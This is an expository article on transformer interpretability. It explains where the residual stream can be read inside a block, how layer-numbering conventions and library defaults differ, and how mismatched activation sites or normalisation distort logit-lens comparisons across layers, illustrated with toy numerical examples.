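# Activation sites in transformer interpretability: where the residual stream is read and when lens readouts can be compared

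## At which points can a transformer's residual stream be read?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each word of a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revise those vectors layer by layer to predict the next word. To study this process, interpretability researchers copy a vector at a specific point in the computation and, for example, train a small classifier on it or translate it back into vocabulary words. That point is called the activation site, and each layer has several.

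Papers usually identify the site by a layer number, but they number layers differently. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) relates brain recordings to internal vectors from "layer 20" of Meta's 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 0 in that paper is the input embedding, before any layer has run, so layer 20 is presumably the vector after 20 layers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) starts counting at 0 with the output of the first layer, so "layer 20" there would be the vector after 21 layers. In that paper, the software also normalises the last layer's vector but none of the earlier ones, and in one case the last layer was the one selected.

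So two researchers can both write "layer 20" of the same model and mean vectors that are one full layer of computation apart. These two papers both explain how they count layers, so a reader can work out the discrepancy. A layer number can also leave open where inside the layer the vector was read.

### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. Older models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 add a second vector for the token's position in the text. Most current models instead encode position inside the layers, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

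The vector at each token position now passes through a stack of blocks ("block" and "layer" mean the same thing here). Each block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer gathers information from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Each sublayer computes an output of the same width as the vector and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it.

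Each token has its own residual stream, a running total to which every sublayer adds its output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the streams of six tokens to six parallel rivers, with sublayer outputs as tributaries and attention as the only place where anything crosses from one river to another. The view of the stream as a shared channel through which all layers communicate, and which does no processing of its own, comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021).

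After the last block, the model normalises the stream one final time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

### What one block computes

The stream tends to get longer with depth, since every block adds to it, and models rescale the vector before a sublayer takes it in. Two formulas are in common use. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (both taken over the coordinates of that one vector), LayerNorm is

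$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i .$$

The gain $g$ and the shift $b$ are parameters that the model learns in training, one number per coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version that leaves the mean alone:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}\, .$$

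When the coordinates of $x$ average to zero, the fractions in the two formulas are equal. In practice, the average is usually close to zero. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between the stream and the vector whose coordinates are all 1, which is a right angle when the mean is zero. The average angle was within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle in six of the models and 101 degrees in the seventh, GPT-2 XL. Doubling $x$ leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged because the RMS doubles too, which will matter below.

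The first transformers normalised the stream itself after every addition. Most models now normalise only the copy that goes into the sublayer and leave the stream untouched. This arrangement, pre-norm, makes training more stable and is "currently the standard" according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). A pre-norm block does the following:

```
resid_mid  = resid_pre + Attn(norm1(resid_pre))
resid_post = resid_mid + MLP(norm2(resid_mid))
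```

Here norm1 and norm2 follow the same formula, each with its own gain. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the same computation in four lines, with a symbol for each intermediate result. Zhang and colleagues omit the normalisation and explain in a footnote that this keeps the additive structure in view. The omission does achieve this, but their equations no longer show two of the points where a vector can be read.

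Counting those two, the block offers seven vectors, in this order:

| Site | What it holds | Kind of vector |
|---|---|---|
| resid_pre | the stream as it enters the block | state |
| norm1(resid_pre) | the input of attention | normalised copy |
| attn_out | the output of attention, before the addition | increment |
| resid_mid | resid_pre + attn_out | state |
| norm2(resid_mid) | the input of the MLP | normalised copy |
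| mlp_out | the output of the MLP, before the addition | increment |
| resid_post | resid_mid + mlp_out | state |

The names of the states and increments come from TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library. Its code documentation, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, maps resid_pre to the input of the block, resid_mid to the input of the second normalisation and resid_post to the output of the block. Some models run attention and the MLP in parallel, and those have no resid_mid. Vectors inside the sublayers, such as attention's queries and keys or the MLP's neurons, usually have other widths, so a program written for stream vectors will normally reject them. The seven vectors in the table all have the same width, so any of them can replace another without causing an error message.

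The normalised copies differ from the stream in direction as well as length. In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found an average length of 12.1 for the stream and 29.5 for the copy that goes into attention, which pointed about 20 degrees away from the stream. The copy that goes into the MLP was rotated by about 25 degrees, and in GPT-Neo 1.3B both angles exceeded 49 degrees. Llama uses RMSNorm, and dividing a vector by a single number doesn't change its direction, so all the rotation in that model must come from the gain, which stretches some coordinates more than others.

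### The output of one block is the input of the next

Nothing happens to the stream between two blocks. For every block $l$ except the last,

$$\text{resid\_post}_l = \text{resid\_pre}_{l+1}.$$

The output of one block and the input to the next are the same vector, so a model with $L$ blocks has $L+1$ distinct stream states at block boundaries: the embedding and the state after each block. Each block also has a state at its middle, which brings the total to $2L+1$. Llama-3.1-8B has 33 boundary states and 32 mid-block states. The output of the final norm is not counted as a stream state because the model never adds it back to the stream.

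The identity explains much of the confusion over numbering. Csordás and colleagues count blocks from 0 and write $h_l$ for the input of block $l$. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) numbers blocks from 1 to $L$ and writes $h^{(l)}$ for the state after block $l$. Index 20 therefore refers to the same vector in both papers, the stream after 20 blocks. If blocks are counted from 0 but the index refers to a block's output, index 20 refers to the stream after 21 blocks. The probe paper from the beginning of this section uses that convention, and software libraries differ among themselves in similar ways.

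The embedding is algebraically a boundary state like the others, but attention has not yet run, so the vector contains nothing about the surrounding words. The EEG paper therefore uses its layer 0 as a context-free target to compare with the contextual layer 20. This context-free vector is the first point in a plot that starts at resid_pre of block 0, but is missing from one that starts at resid_post of block 0.

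### States and increments

Unrolling the block equations from the bottom gives the stream as a sum,

$$\text{resid\_post}_l = \text{embedding} + \sum_{k=0}^{l}\left(\text{attn\_out}_k + \text{mlp\_out}_k\right).$$

A stream state is the sum of all the terms on the right-hand side. A sublayer output is one of those terms, so it shows what that sublayer changed but does not by itself show what the stream contained before.

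The residual stream and the update a sublayer adds to it can favor different tokens. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens, where token A's score is the first coordinate and token B's is the second. If resid_pre is (6, 0) and attn_out is (−1, 2), then resid_mid is their sum, (5, 2). Token A leads 5 to 2 in resid_mid, but token B leads 2 to −1 in attn_out. Both readings are correct, since the first describes the stream's state after attention and the second describes the change attention made.

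Csordás and colleagues measured each block's contribution, resid_post − resid_pre, throughout Llama 3.1 70B. In much of the first half of the model, contributions pointed partly against the stream, which they interpret as erasing features that were already present. From around the middle, blocks mostly reinforced what was there, and their contributions became much smaller relative to the stream. The researchers caution that the interpretation of erasing and strengthening is rough, since models probably store many features in overlapping directions. Someone who meant to read the stream but accidentally captured the contributions would be looking at different vectors and would see a different pattern across layers.

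TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a guide to the library's site names, lists the output of the attention module twice. One entry gives its older name as attn_out. The other describes it as the residual stream after attention and gives its older name as resid_mid. These are different vectors, since attn_out is what attention adds to the residual stream and resid_mid is the sum. The code documentation identifies only attn_out as the attention module's output, and resid_mid as the input of the second normalisation. Someone using the guide alone could easily mistake the increment for the residual stream itself.

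TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a copy of the library's source code, contains one function that returns accumulated residual stream states and another that returns the individual components added to the stream. For a model with eight blocks, the first returns nine vectors, or 17 if mid-block states are included. The second, when restricted to attention, returns ten: the token embedding, the position embedding and eight attention outputs.

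### The logit lens

The most common way of making a stream vector legible is to treat it as though it were the last one. Take a state $h$ from anywhere in the model, apply the final norm and the unembedding, and read off the scores:

$$\text{logits}(h) = W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h).$$

A softmax turns these into probabilities, and the most probable tokens form the readout. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, with experiments on the largest version of GPT-2.

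That model has 48 blocks, a residual stream with 1600 coordinates, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist fed it the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at each depth. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, middle layers gave guesses of the right general type, and the guesses then settled towards the model's actual output. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to "oregressive". The readouts almost never resembled the input token, even after the first block.

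Formally, the lens needs only a constant stream width to work at any depth. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) bases the method on the fact that the stream has $d$ coordinates at every layer and the output head accepts any vector with $d$ coordinates. Pre-norm also helps. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a chess-playing network with the older post-norm arrangement, points out that normalisation in pre-norm models never alters the stream directly, so an intermediate state can go straight to the final norm and the output head.

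A matching width guarantees that the multiplication will run, but not that the result is meaningful, as nostalgebraist recognized from the start. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors in every layer. No information would be lost, but the lens would output gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, real models behave better because each block computes $x + f(x)$, which tends to keep the stream in the same coordinates unless there is some reason to change. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes that the lens in effect sets the contributions of all remaining layers to zero, so the readout shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that point.

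The formula can also be applied to increments and normalised copies, but RMSNorm removes differences in scale between vectors. In the toy example with the gain set to 1, normalisation turns the state (5, 2) into roughly (1.31, 0.53) and the increment (−1, 2) into (−0.63, 1.26). Before normalisation, A led by 3 points in the state and B led by 3 in the increment. Afterwards, A leads by only about 0.8 and B by about 1.9, so attention's push towards B looks more than twice as strong as the stream's preference for A. This happens because the final norm divides each vector by its own RMS, which hides the fact that the increment was much shorter than the state. To split a state's logits into contributions that add up, one has to divide every term by the RMS of the whole state. With a normalised copy, the second normalisation cancels the rescaling from the first, but the block's gain stays in the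 vector and distorts the scores.

Even the definition of the lens varies a little. nostalgebraist read block outputs after layer normalisation but before the learned gain. Elhage and colleagues, who ignore normalisation in most of their paper, describe the method as $W_U$ times the stream. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) includes the full final norm and takes $h$ at the output of each layer. At the last layer, this version returns the model's own prediction exactly, which provides a check that the final norm and the unembedding are in the right place.

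The TransformerLens source includes a worked example on the eight-block model. For the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the", the code finds the rank of " road" at each block boundary, with the top token ranked 0. The ranks from the embedding to the output of the last block are 4442, 382, 982, 1160, 408, 145, 78, 387 and 6. " road" has rank 78 at the input of block 6 and rank 387 at its output, and a researcher could label either figure "layer 6".

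## Why do mismatched activation sites make layer comparisons invalid?

In the chicken joke, " road" has rank 145 at the input of block 5, rank 78 at that block's output and rank 387 at the output of block 6. If a researcher records the input rank for block 5 and the output rank for block 6, the token seems to fall 242 places from one block to the next. Reading both blocks at their inputs shows it climbing from 145 to 78, while reading both at their outputs shows it falling from 78 to 387. All three ranks are correct, but the 242-place fall spans two blocks of computation, although the labels suggest only one.

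In general, let $r(l,s)$ be a readout at layer $l$ and site $s$. It can be a rank, a logit, a probability, a classifier's score or any other number that depends on one vector. The difference between two readouts splits into two terms:

$$r(l_2,s_2)-r(l_1,s_1)=\underbrace{\big[r(l_2,s_2)-r(l_1,s_2)\big]}_{\text{depth}}+\underbrace{\big[r(l_1,s_2)-r(l_1,s_1)\big]}_{\text{site}}$$

The depth term compares two layers at the same site, and the site term compares two sites in the same layer. For " road" the depth term is 387 − 78 = 309 and the site term is 78 − 145 = −67, which add up to 242. A researcher who has only the 145 and the 387 can calculate this sum but needs a third reading, here the 78, to separate the two terms. When $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the same site, the site term is zero, so the difference between the two readings equals the depth term.

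### Three blocks and two tokens

A small made-up model illustrates the consequences. Its residual stream has two coordinates, and its unembedding is the identity matrix, so the first coordinate is token A's score and the second is token B's. The final norm is RMSNorm with every gain set to 1. It divides both coordinates by the same positive number, which doesn't change which is larger, so the token with the larger coordinate gets the higher score. The model has three blocks, numbered from 1. Each cell of the table gives the stream as (A, B), along with the leading token and the size of its lead before normalisation.

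| Block | resid_pre | resid_mid | resid_post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3), B by 2 | (2, 3), B by 1 | (3, 4), B by 1 |
| 2 | (3, 4), B by 1 | (6, 4), A by 2 | (6, 7), B by 1 |
| 3 | (6, 7), B by 1 | (10, 7), A by 3 | (10, 8), A by 2 |
| First block with A ahead | none | 2 | 3 |

Attention adds 1, 3 and 4 points to token A in blocks 1, 2 and 3, and nothing to token B. The MLP adds 1 point to both tokens in block 1, then 3 points to B in block 2 and 1 point to B in block 3.

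A takes the lead in block 2 when the stream is read after attention, and in block 3 when it is read at block outputs. A never leads at block inputs, because the only block boundary where it is ahead is the output of the last block, which no later block takes as input. So if one laboratory reads this model at resid_mid and another reads an exact copy at resid_post, A will seem to take the lead one block earlier in the first laboratory's copy.

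The split between depth and site also depends on the route taken between the two readings. A leads by 2 at resid_mid of block 2 and trails by 1 at resid_post of block 1, a difference of 3 points. The formula above goes through resid_mid of block 1 and attributes all 3 points to depth. Going through resid_post of block 2 is equally valid and attributes all 3 to site. The answers disagree because the gap between mid and post is 0 in block 1 and 3 in block 2. For the same reason, a "site correction" estimated in one layer can't simply be subtracted in all the others.

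In a real model, results can differ sharply between sites within one layer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 36-layer model that answers questions about images. They used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the right answer, for instance by giving an ostrich a third leg. They ran the model on the normal picture, replaced the last prompt token's vector at a single site with the one from the edited picture, let the run continue, and measured how far the scores moved towards the edited count. This is an intervention, not a lens readout, but its result is also specific to a layer and a site. The effect was 0.067 at the input of layer 27, 0.227 after its attention sublayer and 0.223 at its output.

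The jump appears at layer 27 in a plot of layer outputs but at layer 28 in a plot of layer inputs. Zhou and colleagues measured all three sites, so they could attribute +0.160 to layer 27's attention and −0.003 to its MLP.

### A constant shift

The mildest mismatch is reading every layer one boundary away from the intended one, for example at block inputs when the labels refer to block outputs. Because each block's output is the next block's input, the series is still correct except for its labels and its two ends. The layer where an answer appears shifts by one, and slopes keep their values but are attributed to the wrong blocks.

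How much this matters depends on how the researcher uses the layer number. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examines a model that answers a question correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another. Using the logit lens, the paper traces the difference to layer 25 of 32, where the first token of the right answer has a probability of 22.2 percent in the good format and 0.3 percent in the bad one. A shifted index wouldn't affect that contrast, since both figures are read from the same point in the same layer. But anyone who relied on the shifted index to repair the fault would change the wrong layer.

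Comparisons between models become less reliable when the shift affects only one of them. Zhou and colleagues also looked for the depth at which changes inside a model begin to predict changes in its answer. They found it at 0.71, 0.59 and 0.77 of total depth in models with 36, 28 and 32 layers, respectively. One layer is about 0.03 of total depth in these models. A one-layer error couldn't explain the gap between 0.59 and the other two figures, but it could halve the gap between 0.71 and 0.77, and opposite errors in those two models could nearly close it.

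A shift of half a block is harder to undo, because the mid column of the table shares no vector with the post column and relabelling can't turn one into the other. The difference would matter in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), which used the logit lens to find a late flip in a model's answer about the length of a list and attributed most of the push in the wrong direction to the MLP. Anyone who read the stream between attention and the MLP would miss most of that push in the block where it happens and find it one block later.

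The effect of a half-block mismatch also varies from model to model. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word and applied the lens before and after attention in each block, and once more at the end. On questions the models got wrong, they used the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right one to track how far each sublayer suppressed the right answer. In the last block of Qwen2.5-3B, attention accounted for about 9 points of suppression and the MLP for another 8, or about 17 in total. In Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 0.2 and 7.5, or 7.7 in total. Someone who measured up to resid_mid in Qwen but up to resid_post in Llama would get 9 and 7.7, and might conclude that the two models behave similarly.

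### A mixed series

A series can also switch sites partway, for example because a script handles some layers differently. The site term then affects some points on the curve and not others.

Mixing block inputs and outputs in one plot produces false plateaus and false jumps. If the plot uses block 4's output and block 5's input, the same vector appears twice and the model seems to have done nothing between the two points. If it uses block 4's input and block 5's output, a single step on the plot includes the changes made by both blocks.

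Mixing resid_mid and resid_post readings can make an entire improvement appear between the wrong blocks. In the made-up model, A's lead at the three block outputs is −1, −1 and 2, so all the improvement appears between blocks 2 and 3. If we read only block 2 at resid_mid instead, the series becomes −1, 2 and 2, and the improvement appears between blocks 1 and 2.

The total is 3 points either way, so adding up the steps won't reveal the mistake. The same is true of *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026), which splits the probability of a predicted token into one share per layer. Each share is the lens's probability at one chosen state minus its probability at the previous chosen state, so the intermediate terms cancel and the shares add up exactly to the total change. This would happen with any ordered selection of states, including one that mixes sites. Nguyen notes that a layer's share depends on which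 other layers are selected.

Nguyen also prefers to define onset strictly, as the earliest layer at which the running total reaches a set fraction of the final change and stays there. This rule filters out brief early peaks only if they appear in the series. The mid column does not include the reversal at block 2's output. In that column, A takes the lead in block 2 and keeps it, so even a strict rule would accept block 2 as the onset.

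When attention and the MLP change a measure in opposite directions, a series that mixes activation sites can zigzag. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports measurements from Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B before attention, after attention (mid) and after the MLP (post). (Pythia runs the two sublayers in parallel, so its mid state is a sum that has to be computed separately.) At the models' bottleneck, attention raised effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads, by 5.4 percent on average, and the MLP lowered it by 6.6 percent. The signs were opposite in all six combinations of model and dataset. Multiplying the two averages gives a net fall of less than 2 percent across the block. The difference between mid and post is therefore about four times the change across the whole block, and a series that alternated between them would mostly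 show the difference between sites rather than the change with depth.

Whole blocks can also oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction). Layers further apart showed no such opposition. In these models, a slope over one block may include a change that the next block partly reverses, and a step that accidentally covers two blocks includes both the change and its partial reversal. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so the same mistake would distort a Llama curve and a GPT-2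 curve differently.

### A vector of another kind

The mismatches so far compare states with other states. A sublayer output is a different quantity, because it is what the sublayer adds to the state. In the made-up model, attention in block 1 adds (1, 0). If that vector replaces block 1's state in the comparison, A appears to lead from the first block, earlier than in any column of the table.

Slopes also become meaningless. After RMSNorm, the three blocks' attention outputs, (1, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), all give A the same lead of 1.41, because the norm divides each vector by its own size. No state in the table gives A a lead of more than 0.39. A curve of attention outputs would be flat even though the contributions quadruple. If one model's curve shows states and another's shows sublayer outputs, the comparison can't show which model reaches its answer first, because only the curve of states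 tracks progress toward an answer.

A normalised vector among raw ones causes subtler errors. The gain left over from the norm distorts its scores, and any measurement that depends on vector length is also wrong. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library typically returns a last hidden state that has already been through the final norm, which creates a false jump at the end of a plot of vector lengths.

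### The denominator changes too

It is tempting to think that a mid readout and a post readout differ by exactly what the lens shows for the MLP output. After all, resid_post is resid_mid plus mlp_out, and the unembedding is linear. The final norm breaks the argument. Write $m$ for resid_mid, $u$ for the MLP output and $\rho(x)$ for the RMS of a vector $x$. Let $w$ be the direction that gives A's lead over B, that is, A's row of the unembedding minus B's row, with the gain multiplied in. Then

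$$r(\text{post})-r(\text{mid})=\frac{w\cdot(m+u)}{\rho(m+u)}-\frac{w\cdot m}{\rho(m)}=\frac{w\cdot u}{\rho(m+u)}+w\cdot m\left[\frac{1}{\rho(m+u)}-\frac{1}{\rho(m)}\right].$$

The fraction with $u$ on top is the MLP's own push. The bracketed part rescales everything that was already in the stream, and it is there even when the MLP favours neither token. The lens applied to the MLP output alone gives something else again, $w\cdot u/\rho(u)$. For the three MLPs in the example, the effects on A's lead are:

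| Block | MLP output | Actual change from mid to post | Lens on the MLP output alone | With a frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | +0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | −0.55 | −1.41 | −0.33 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −0.13 | −1.41 | −0.11 |

In block 1, the MLP adds the same amount to both tokens, but B's lead shrinks because the vector got longer. In blocks 2 and 3, a push of 3 points and a push of 1 look the same when the lens is applied to the MLP output alone.

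Freezing the denominator means dividing every vector by the same RMS, usually that of the final state, which is 9.06 in the example. This restores additivity, so the change from mid to post exactly equals the frozen reading of the MLP output. The embedding and the six sublayer outputs contribute −2, 1, 0, 3, −3, 4 and −1 points to A's lead. These add up to 2, and dividing by 9.06 gives 0.22, the model's actual final lead. However, a frozen readout of an intermediate state no longer shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

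Some written accounts are imprecise about this. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the final logit a linear function of the summed layer outputs, which is true only while the denominator stays fixed. The formulas in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), as printed, normalise each attention head's output separately, which would give the fourth column of the table rather than the fifth. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) omits the final norm and projects the difference between two prompts' states directly, so it has no denominator to vary.

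TransformerLens supports both treatments. By default it divides all components by one saved scale, but for the logit lens it can recompute the scale for each state. Its function for accumulated states selects one of these treatments automatically. If a user requests normalised states for the whole model, the function computes a separate scale for each state. If the user requests them only up to an earlier block, it applies the scale saved at that block to all of them. A plot of the first half of the model will therefore disagree with the same layers in a full plot, even when every site is correct.

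A frozen contribution also differs from the effect of removing a component. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the difference for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens. They subtracted a head's output from the final stream, renormalised the remainder and recorded how much the correct token's logit changed. On average, the frozen contribution differed from this direct effect by 49 percent of the effect's size. In a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the discrepancy was zero. The two also differ in the made-up model, where removing block 2's MLP output from the final state leaves (10, 5). The direct effect on A's lead is therefore −0.41, against a frozen contribution of −0.33.

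Baroni and colleagues treat this gap as an error in the frozen method. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. When a component is removed, the denominator shrinks and everything else grows, which partly makes up for the loss and makes the component look less important than it was. The paper deliberately freezes the denominator to keep this compensation out of the measurement. Recomputing the denominator shows what would happen without the component, while freezing it shows how much of the existing score came from the component. The frozen figure is the right one for dividing a difference between mid and post among sublayers.

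With RMSNorm, the denominator can't change which token ranks first, because it divides all the logits by the same positive number. With LayerNorm, the ranking can change because the learned shift isn't divided by the denominator. Under either norm, the denominator can change probabilities and slopes, and so can affect an onset rule such as "the first layer where the answer passes 50 percent."

### Why the error is hard to see

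Each sublayer adds a vector that is fairly small compared with the residual stream. If the added vector is orthogonal to the stream and $\varepsilon$ times as long, the cosine between the states before and after is $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. An addition a third as long as the stream still leaves a cosine of 0.95. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between successive layers in parts of a model's later half, such as layers 23 to 28. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports the same closeness between neighbouring layers in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and finds that similarity falls as the layers get further apart. A vector read from the neighbouring site therefore has about the right length and direction, and usually produces plausible tokens.

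Even very similar states can give different readouts. Cosine similarity depends on all the coordinates, but which of two tokens scores higher depends on a single direction. In the made-up model, the states before and after block 2's MLP have a cosine similarity of 0.96 but different top tokens. A lens fitted at one site can also fail at another where the states are this similar.

The similarity also varies within a model. Csordás and colleagues noticed that the later blocks of Llama 3.1 70B make small contributions, which seem to grow again in the last few layers. A site error may therefore look harmless in a spot check in the later middle of a model but do real damage near the output, where Datta and colleagues also found most of the suppression.

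A mismatch is sometimes obvious from the results. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) describes an experiment that copied a state from a run with a correct answer into a run with a wrong one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the correct answer's score came back. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average effect was close to zero throughout. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was at least 100 percent at every layer, including the first, and averaged 138 percent on one group of questions. This happened because StableLM's code stores its blocks under a different name, and on that code path the indices of the saved states did not match those of the layers that received them, so every layer got a nearly finished state. The paper drops StableLM-2 from its causal conclusions. A mismatch of only one layer boundary would not have produced such an absurd figure, so it would have been harder to notice.

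### When a mismatch does little harm

Some claims are coarse enough to hold even if the activation site is off by one layer boundary. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tests models on stories about family relationships and finds that the lens begins to show family words about two-thirds of the way through every model. In a 32-layer model, one boundary is 3 percent of the depth, so an off-by-one error would not change this finding. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a small Qwen model to each layer of a larger one and found that layers at the same relative depth match best. These matches form a diagonal in the grid of layer pairs, and an off-by-one error in either model would shift it by only one cell.

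Two readings from one layer can be compared safely if they come from the same site, as with the two prompt formats at layer 25. The family-story paper also reports that in some of the larger models, the right answer begins to emerge several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. A constant shift would not change that gap, because it would move both curves equally. The gap would not be reliable in a mixed series, where a difference of a layer or two could appear or disappear depending on which layers were shifted.

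If two sets of activations are known to be offset by one whole block, the researcher only has to relabel the layers and record whichever end state is missing. If the offset is half a block, the researcher needs to record new vectors, unless they also saved the MLP outputs and can add them to the existing ones. Neither correction makes readouts from distant layers fully comparable, because the coordinates can change with depth.

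## Which activations do common software libraries return for a given layer number?

An offset of one block usually comes from the software, and relabeling the layers fixes it once someone notices. Suppose a researcher wants the residual stream of the 32-block Llama-3.1-8B after 20 blocks. In Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for loading open models, this vector is entry 20 of a list called `hidden_states`. A forward hook, which is code that copies a module's output, gives the same vector at block 19 because block numbers start at 0.

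Other tools follow one convention or the other. NNsight lets researchers read and change values inside a running Hugging Face model. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives each part the same name in every model. vLLM, an engine built to run models quickly, can save intermediate states to disk while it processes a prompt. The table shows where each tool keeps the state after 20 blocks and after all 32.

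| Interface | First index | Index k returns | After 20 blocks | After 32 blocks | Final norm on the last entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers `hidden_states` (Llama, Qwen2) | 0, the embedding | stream after k blocks, except at the last index | 20 | missing | yes |
| Forward hook on a Transformers block | 0 | output of block k | 19 | 31 | no |
| TransformerLens `resid_pre` | 0, the embedding | input of block k | 20 | missing | no |
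| TransformerLens `resid_post` | 0 | output of block k | 19 | 31 | no |
| NNsight, `output` of a block | 0 | output of block k | 19 | 31 | no |
| nnterp `layers_output` | 0 | output of block k | 19 | 31 | no |
| vLLM extraction | 1 in the published examples | stream after k blocks | 20 | 32 | no |

A researcher who replaces a hook with `hidden_states` and keeps the old layer numbers therefore reads every state one block too early. The last column matters only at the end of the model, but it leads to mistakes that are harder to recognise than this one-block shift.

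### The last entry in Hugging Face's list

For a model with $L$ blocks, `hidden_states` has $L+1$ entries. An appendix to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes them for Llama and Qwen2 models, based on the source code of Transformers 5.19.0. Entry 0 is the embedding. For $i$ from 1 to $L-1$, entry $i$ is the residual stream after $i$ blocks, with no normalisation. Entry $L$ is the last block's output with the final RMSNorm applied.

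The last entry in the list is a normalised copy of the final stream state, and the unnormalised state is missing. Counting the entries can't reveal this, because the list has $L+1$ entries and the model has the same number of stream states at its block boundaries. In *Last layer hidden state*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a user had received 13 entries from the 12-block GPT-2 and could not tell whether the last one came from before or after the final norm. Returning the normalised state is convenient for anyone who only wants the model's prediction, since multiplying it by the unembedding gives the logits directly.

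The probe paper trains classifiers to recognise harmful requests from a model's internal vectors. It discards the embedding, so its "layer j" is entry j+1 of the list. It chooses the best layer separately for each of eight splits of the data. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the chosen layer was between 17 and 19 for seven splits and 27, the last layer, for the other. The result for that split is the only one in the paper that depends on a normalised vector.

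The harm is probably small. Before training, the paper divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the training prompts, which cancels the gain because the gain multiplies a coordinate by the same number in every prompt. This does not cancel the division by the RMS, which differs from token to token, or any difference in gains between the original model and the later model on which the paper reuses the classifier. The paper also repeats its analysis with the layer fixed at 18 for this model and gets the same overall result.

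The source code check may not cover the version of Transformers that produced the results. The paper's installation script doesn't fix a version, and the hosted notebook service where the experiments ran had version 5.20.1 when the author checked afterwards.

### Normalising the last state twice

The last entry of `hidden_states` has already been through the final norm. If a logit lens loop applies the final norm and the unembedding to every entry, it normalizes the last one twice and gives the wrong result for that entry only.

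Write $\rho(x)$ for the RMS of $x$, as before, and $g\odot x$ for the vector obtained by multiplying each coordinate of $x$ by its own gain. One pass through RMSNorm gives

$$y=\frac{g\odot x}{\rho(x)} .$$

A second pass takes $y$ as its input. The RMS of $y$ is $\rho(g\odot x)/\rho(x)$, so $\rho(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{g\odot y}{\rho(y)}=\frac{g^2\odot x}{\rho(g\odot x)} .$$

The result weights each coordinate by the square of its gain. This gives too much weight to coordinates with large gains, unless all the gains are equal, in which case the extra factor cancels too and the second pass changes nothing.

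Take two tokens whose scores are the two coordinates, with gains $g=(1, 1.4)$ and a final state $x=(3, 2)$. The scores are in the ratio 3 to 2.8 after one pass, so token A leads, but 3 to 3.92 after two, so token B leads. With the denominators included, A's probability falls from about 52 percent to 42 percent. B overtakes A because its gain is 1.4 times A's, while A's score after the first pass was only 1.07 times B's. In a real model, each token's score combines thousands of coordinates, so no single pair of gains determines the outcome. Real gains can still be quite uneven. Gupta and colleagues found that those inside Llama-3-8B's blocks rotate vectors by 20 degrees or more.

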